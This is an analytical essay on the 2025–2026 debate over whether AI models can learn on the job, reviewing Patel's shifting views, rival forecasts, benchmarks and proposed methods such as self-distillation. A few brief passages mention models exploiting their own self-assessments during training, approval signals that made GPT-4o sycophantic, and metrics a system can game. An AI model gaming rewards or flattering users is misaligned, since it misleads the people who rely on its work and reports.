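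Within six months, Patel (2025) had scaled back the corollary. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected diminishing returns from adding copies. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He guessed that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. If, for example, it grew with the square root, a thousand copies would learn 32 times as much as one, and a million would learn 1,000 times as much. Steinhardt's 2,500 years of learning a day would fall to two and a half years a day, still assuming that nothing is lost when the copies' learning is merged.

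### Better notes, better tools

Mowshowitz disputed the claim that notes and prompts can't substitute for on-the-job learning. If a model becomes useful after seeing Patel rewrite four paragraphs, Patel could save a good selection of rewritten paragraphs and load them at the start of every session. If an agent keeps undoing an optimization, a programmer could add a code comment explaining why the optimization is there, as programmers do for each other. Mowshowitz thought that perhaps ten tricks of this kind, with a team working on them, would fix most of what Patel complained about.

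He also attacked the saxophone analogy, arguing that the next student can have millions of tokens of notes and look up billions more, and that the teacher can send in the same student in the same state as often as necessary. The student can also write software. Mowshowitz was confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly, which would give the customer the music without the language model playing the instrument.

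His other complaint was that Patel compared a hundred hours of tinkering with the enormous investment in training a person. Doctors in the United States train for years after college before they are worth their cost, and many employees in other fields aren't profitable for years either. Mowshowitz accepted an estimate from Claude that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little less than half of that learning done on the job. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would then spend about 1,000 hours learning. The comparison isn't exact, since Patel's hundred hours were the teacher's time and the 1,000 hours are the learner's, but it shows how little anyone had yet invested in teaching a model a particular job.

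These replies work well when somebody can put the lesson into words or a program. On Continual Learning Bench, agents improved most on tasks where keeping good records was enough, and barely improved at poker, which depends on judging an opponent. Mowshowitz's robot needs a programmer, which is reasonable for playing the saxophone but expensive for the many small judgments in an office job.

Patel made this point in December with a story about a dinner. A biologist said her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought both were right, but that the researcher had missed what makes people valuable. A person can learn each small task from a few remarks, whereas an AI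 model would need a training pipeline built for the way this one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next task.

How serious this is depends on how much of people's time it takes to build a pipeline. If one takes 20 hours to build and saves five minutes a day, it takes 240 working days to recover the time, and the laboratory may have changed its slides by then. If a coding agent builds it and the biologist spends only an hour labelling examples, that falls to 12 working days, leaving aside the price of the agent. Coding agents have improved so much since that dinner that this version of the objection is much weaker now. But somebody still has to notice that the task is worth automating and check the labels, and even an hour is too much for a task that comes up only twice.

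### A gap of degree

Greenblatt agreed with much of the June 2025 essay, including the date of about 2032, but denied that human learning is different in kind from training. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting a lot on the basis of that single case. He thought reinforcement learning could do the same, but that it currently does it worse because models learn little from each example and their judgments of their own work don't hold up well once training starts to exploit them. He expected developers to make progress on both problems.

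But a large enough difference of degree can decide whether a model can do a job. In June 2026, Patel estimated that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as a person. Taken literally, this means that the 400 million requests Cursor Tab handles in a day could teach it what a person learns from 400. A single employer could never supply enough experience for a model that learned at this rate. Patel also doubted that the gap was closing. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), he suggested that developers had mostly broadened and improved the training data and had not made the networks learn much more from it.

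The gap looks very different for in-context learning, where GPT-6 Astra needed less experience than people to learn the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. When O'Neill's team trained twenty facts into a model's weights one after another, the model could correctly answer fewer than half of the questions about the earlier ones. Greenblatt thought that better continual learning might well come through in-context learning, and the evidence since then supports him. The remaining problem is making lessons last after the session in which a model learns them.

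His other objection was that models usually fail for other reasons first. In mid-2025, models couldn't match a human software engineer who had three hours for a task, and Greenblatt attributed this to their being bad agents, or simply confused. Learning on the job would have helped them little while they failed for those reasons. He thought Patel's podcast tasks might be an exception, but a fairly easy one to fix, since ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably work. Nobody had made this into an easy product because developers could gain more from other work. He also predicted that companies would fully automate AI research before models learned on the job as efficiently as the best people.

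Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, disagreed with Patel mainly about the later date. He gave even odds of human-like on-the-job learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer in early 2028 and then to speed up research so much that an invention otherwise due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. "AI 2027" depicts a gradual transition in which a company fine-tunes its model every week, and later every day, using data that increasingly comes from real work. Cursor's five-hour rounds are already more frequent than that, for one kind of work.

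### "Solved in a satisfying way"

In the summer of 2025, Amodei suggested that the problem is easier than it seems. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he suggested that developers may not need to solve it, arguing that broad training and long contexts together might be enough. *Ingest*, a set of notes on the interview, records that he was almost certain about coding and mathematics but more hesitant about science and writing novels, where it is harder to check whether the model has done well. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, is more confident and expects developers to get something indistinguishable from human learning just by scaling up their systems.

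There is some precedent for a sudden solution. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, remarked that the lack of on-the-job learning looked like a limitation that would hold until somebody discovered a trick, as happened with reasoning. Patel had used the same example to argue the opposite, noting that training a model to solve checkable problems sounds simple, yet two years passed between the launch of GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Mowshowitz answered that most of this time was spent having the idea and committing to it, and that implementing it took about four months. On either account, it is hard to predict when a solution will arrive, because outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory has already had the idea.

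According to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), Douglas said on the podcast *No Priors* that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way in 2026". Researchers at Google DeepMind also named 2026 as the decisive year.

By 5 December 2026, no leading developer had released a general-purpose model that updates its weights from its customers' work. Cursor does this for a coding agent, with modest measured gains. Claude has a memory that users can read and edit, and agents can keep notes and use long contexts. Continual learning doesn't require changing the weights, so these tools could generously be called a solution, but the standard also includes getting better with experience. In Continual Learning Bench, the best systems, none of which used the newest models, achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

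Bing Liu, the textbook author, set a stricter standard for human-level learning in comments to Transformer. The system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting what it already knew. No released model does all three. In August, Patel was still describing continual learning as a future development. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton estimates that language models have captured about a quarter of intelligence.

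Douglas's prediction has therefore failed unless a solution appears in the last weeks of the year. A company may have one that it hasn't released, and Anthropic does have stronger models that the public can't use. But "solved" should mean at least that customers have the solution or that outsiders can test it.

### Why train skills in beforehand?

In the December 2025 essay, Patel pointed out that developers were paying a whole industry to build practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be unnecessary if models could soon learn on the job, since people don't rehearse every piece of software they might ever need. If models won't soon be able to learn this way, he concluded, AGI isn't close.

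He considered two answers. One was that the companies need these skills only to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's basic learning abilities would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. He also noted that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills, so the companies must have had other reasons for teaching them.

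The other answer was that teaching a skill once, during training, may be cheaper than teaching it again for every customer. Patel agreed for browsers and other common tools, and considered sharing knowledge across copies one of AI's key advantages. But he thought people underestimated how much of a job is specific to one company.

*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) described a data-generation industry worth $10 billion in November 2026. Experts build realistic sets of documents, spreadsheets and success criteria for tasks such as a cross-border company buyout, and the leading laboratories still buy environments like these by the thousands.

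Buying training environments is reasonable evidence that AI companies don't expect models to pick up such work unaided in the next year or so. It is weak evidence about what they expect by 2029. A company that was sure of having a human-like learner in three years would still want to sell a better model next spring, and environments bought today can improve models within a release or two. Trained skills may also be useful to a model that learns on the job, just as school is useful to people who will learn the rest at work.

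Patel also rejected the explanation that firms are simply slow to adopt new technology. Borrowing an example from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he argued that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, and that an AI with human abilities should fit in faster. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that liked one copy could hire more without risking a bad hire. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and the AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude less. The argument is good against anyone who thinks today's models are already like people on a server, but weaker against those who think models are useful in a different way. A firm that uses software to do half of a job has to reorganise the other half, which takes time even if the software is excellent.

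### Getting lessons back into the weights

By June 2026, Patel was focusing more on how models would learn from deployment than on whether they could. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he estimated that a lab uses 30% to 50% of its computation to serve customers, and that this does nothing to improve the model. He compared the model to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

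Patel explained the limits of classroom training using his own term, "grindable". A task is grindable if a developer can run thousands of attempts at once on identical copies of it. Coding is grindable because a program and its tests fit in a container that a computer can duplicate. Anyone can check whether an agent ordered the right item online, but the task isn't grindable because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents using its checkout. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding. Developers can build imitations of common websites, and coding agents may soon do it for them. But nobody can build an imitation of a court case, an election or a new business and run it a thousand times, and a single real attempt may take years to produce a result.

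For this kind of work, a model has to learn from a few real experiences. It can do so in context, but Patel thinks that contexts can't simply keep growing as a model learns from more users. He compared how much a network stores for each token. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

in the weights: 70 billion × 16 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits a token

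in the context: 320 kilobytes ≈ 2.6 million bits a token

The difference is about 35 million-fold. Keeping so much detail lets a model learn from a single remark, but it also makes long contexts take up a lot of memory. Patel thinks that compressing experience into the weights gives people good intuitions, since someone who remembers every word of every meeting isn't necessarily wiser for it.

His preferred method is self-distillation, with the finished session as the teacher's context. He also proposed a more speculative method he calls dreaming, in which the model would build a simulation of its workplace and practise there, using computation in place of real experience. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, works this way. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person who had practised for as long, because it simulates dozens of games for every step in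 the real one. An assistant at the London firm could build a copy of the filing program and practise on it overnight, but it would have more trouble simulating the partners' taste in letters.

Patel pictures an AI in late 2027 that works alongside a person for a week. The person then gives it a thumbs up or down, and after a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the AI learned. Every user's sessions would improve the model for everyone, and this would become the main way that AI gets better. Late 2027 is much earlier than 2032, although the system he describes could fall well short of a human learner. The methods also have further to go than he suggests. In O'Neill's test on a small model, self-distillation kept less than a third of the answers after twenty facts. A weekly thumbs up is also the sort of approval signal that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and it doesn't show which of the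 week's lessons were true.

Two months later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he repeated that no sequence of written notes would let a new student play the saxophone. Most of the essay was about what would happen once models could learn for themselves. In December he had expected that the first company to succeed would not gain a runaway advantage, because rivals would soon copy the method and extra copies would bring diminishing returns. Now he expected being ahead to become more valuable, since the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn the most from it. Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it, and in such a race that would have meant giving up four months of learning. Customers would also lose something by switching, as a firm does when it replaces an employee who has months of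 experience there. This is consistent with diminishing returns, because a firm that switches loses what its own assistant has learned, even if the millionth copy adds little to the shared model.

The August essay also explains why private weights might not help a small firm. A server runs a large model efficiently only if it produces many replies at once, more than 2,400 for the open model DeepSeek V3 by Patel's estimate. A large company could have enough requests to run its own weights efficiently, but a single user might get a hundredth of the work from the same chips, or less. Small additions such as LoRA avoid much of this penalty, so the full penalty applies only if a firm's lessons require changing all the weights.

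### A Millennium Prize problem but no video editor

On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was most of a decade away.

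Eleven days later, Patel (2026) answered objections to the essay in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* and showed how much of his old view he had kept. One reader doubted that Patel used these systems in a real job, because the reader's own daily experience with them was so different. Patel replied that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor".

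| Question | Patel in 2025 | Patel in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can notes make up for missing on-the-job learning? | No | No |
| Can today's models do most white-collar jobs? | No | No |
| Could AI without this ability automate AI research, and so lead to AI that has it? | Very implausible | Likely, and soon |
| Would the first company with continual learning pull far ahead? | No | Its advantage would grow |
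| When will AI be able to do nearly all knowledge work? | In a decade or two | By 2030 |

The change in the third row led to the change in the last. Patel concluded from mathematics that a system can be far better than people at one kind of work while lacking abilities that everyone has. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, though Patel says they can't ask powerful questions or open up new fields. He thinks AI research suits such a system even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things as well as settle conjectures, while AI companies mainly want methods that make a model train faster or perform better, and will use them without a theory. Many of these methods combine known ideas, which models are good at doing. Douglas has told him that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years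 earlier because the parts already existed.

He also cited evidence that the acceleration has begun. The evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. invertedpassion urges some caution because Anthropic kept METR from publishing many data points and benefits from appearing to make fast progress when its shares are about to go on sale.

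Cindy Wu, a critic on X, objected that the hard part of research is defining a measure that a system can't game. Patel answered that several good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how many open problems it solves, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

For on-the-job learning, his answer is hard to reconcile with his own June essay. To find out whether an assistant is better in its sixth month than in its first, somebody has to employ it for six months, so researchers can't quickly repeat the experiment many times. A new video game takes only hours, which makes it a far more convenient test, but GPT-6 Astra already does well at such games and still can't work as Patel's editor. Automated researchers would need simulated jobs that are long and varied enough to stand in for real ones. They may well be able to build them, but human-like learning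 on the job could still be one of the slower things for them to perfect, even if they speed up most of AI research.

Other forecasters disagree. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029. The AI researcher Ege Erdil puts that chance at about 20%, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance that AI able to take over AI research would arrive in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

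### Research tasks and whole jobs

The Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence about research but weak evidence about jobs. *Live Science* reported in September 2026, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 agents worked on it. Over 88 hours, that is roughly a hundred years of continuous work. None of them had months of experience with an employer, and they didn't need it, because the problem is the same for everyone and a computer can check the proof. But a video editor has to satisfy a particular podcaster and his audience, which no program can check.

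AI research lies between the two. Many of its results are easy to measure, and an improvement that one agent finds can go into the next model, whereas each firm has to teach its own customs to each assistant. But long projects depend on knowing what the team has already tried and why it failed. *An AI Skeptic's Case for Recursive Self-Improvement* answers that human researchers have this long-term memory and can use it to improve AI, so the models don't need their own. That is enough for a large speed-up while people stay in charge of the work, but not enough to replace them unless the team's records contain what its members remember. Unlike most employers, an AI laboratory can also train its next model on its own researchers' sessions without needing a customer's permission.

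*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how far this has gone. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Over those seven months, OpenAI improved its models in the usual way, by releasing new ones. This fits Greenblatt's view that other limits were stopping the models first, and that developers could remove those limits without on-the-job learning.

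The failures are harder to interpret. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Serving code may depend on details of OpenAI's systems that an experienced engineer knows and an agent doesn't, which would support Patel's argument, or it may just be harder to write. OpenAI could find out by measuring its agents' gain on these tasks, as Continual Learning Bench does on its own tasks.

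Evidence from ordinary software companies is similarly mixed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads didn't rise to match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

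If Patel is right, we should expect a gap between coding activity and releases. Writing code is a task, but the job also includes deciding what to build, fitting it into an old system and knowing which customers will complain, which people learn over years. But even an AI that learned perfectly would produce a gap, at least for a while, if people still had to review every change or if customers didn't want more software. The second study suggests that the extra code was about as good as the old code, so careless work probably doesn't explain the gap at that firm, but the other explanations remain possible.

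A firm could test these explanations with an inexpensive experiment. It would give two similar teams the same coding agent for six months, let one team's agent keep its notes and clear the other's every Friday, and compare how many features each team shipped and how much correction its agent needed. If missing experience is holding agents back, the first team should pull further ahead each month. If the two teams stay level, either the notes are too poor to carry the lessons, as Patel would say, or something else is limiting the agents. Training private weights on the same six months of work would help distinguish between these two possibilities.
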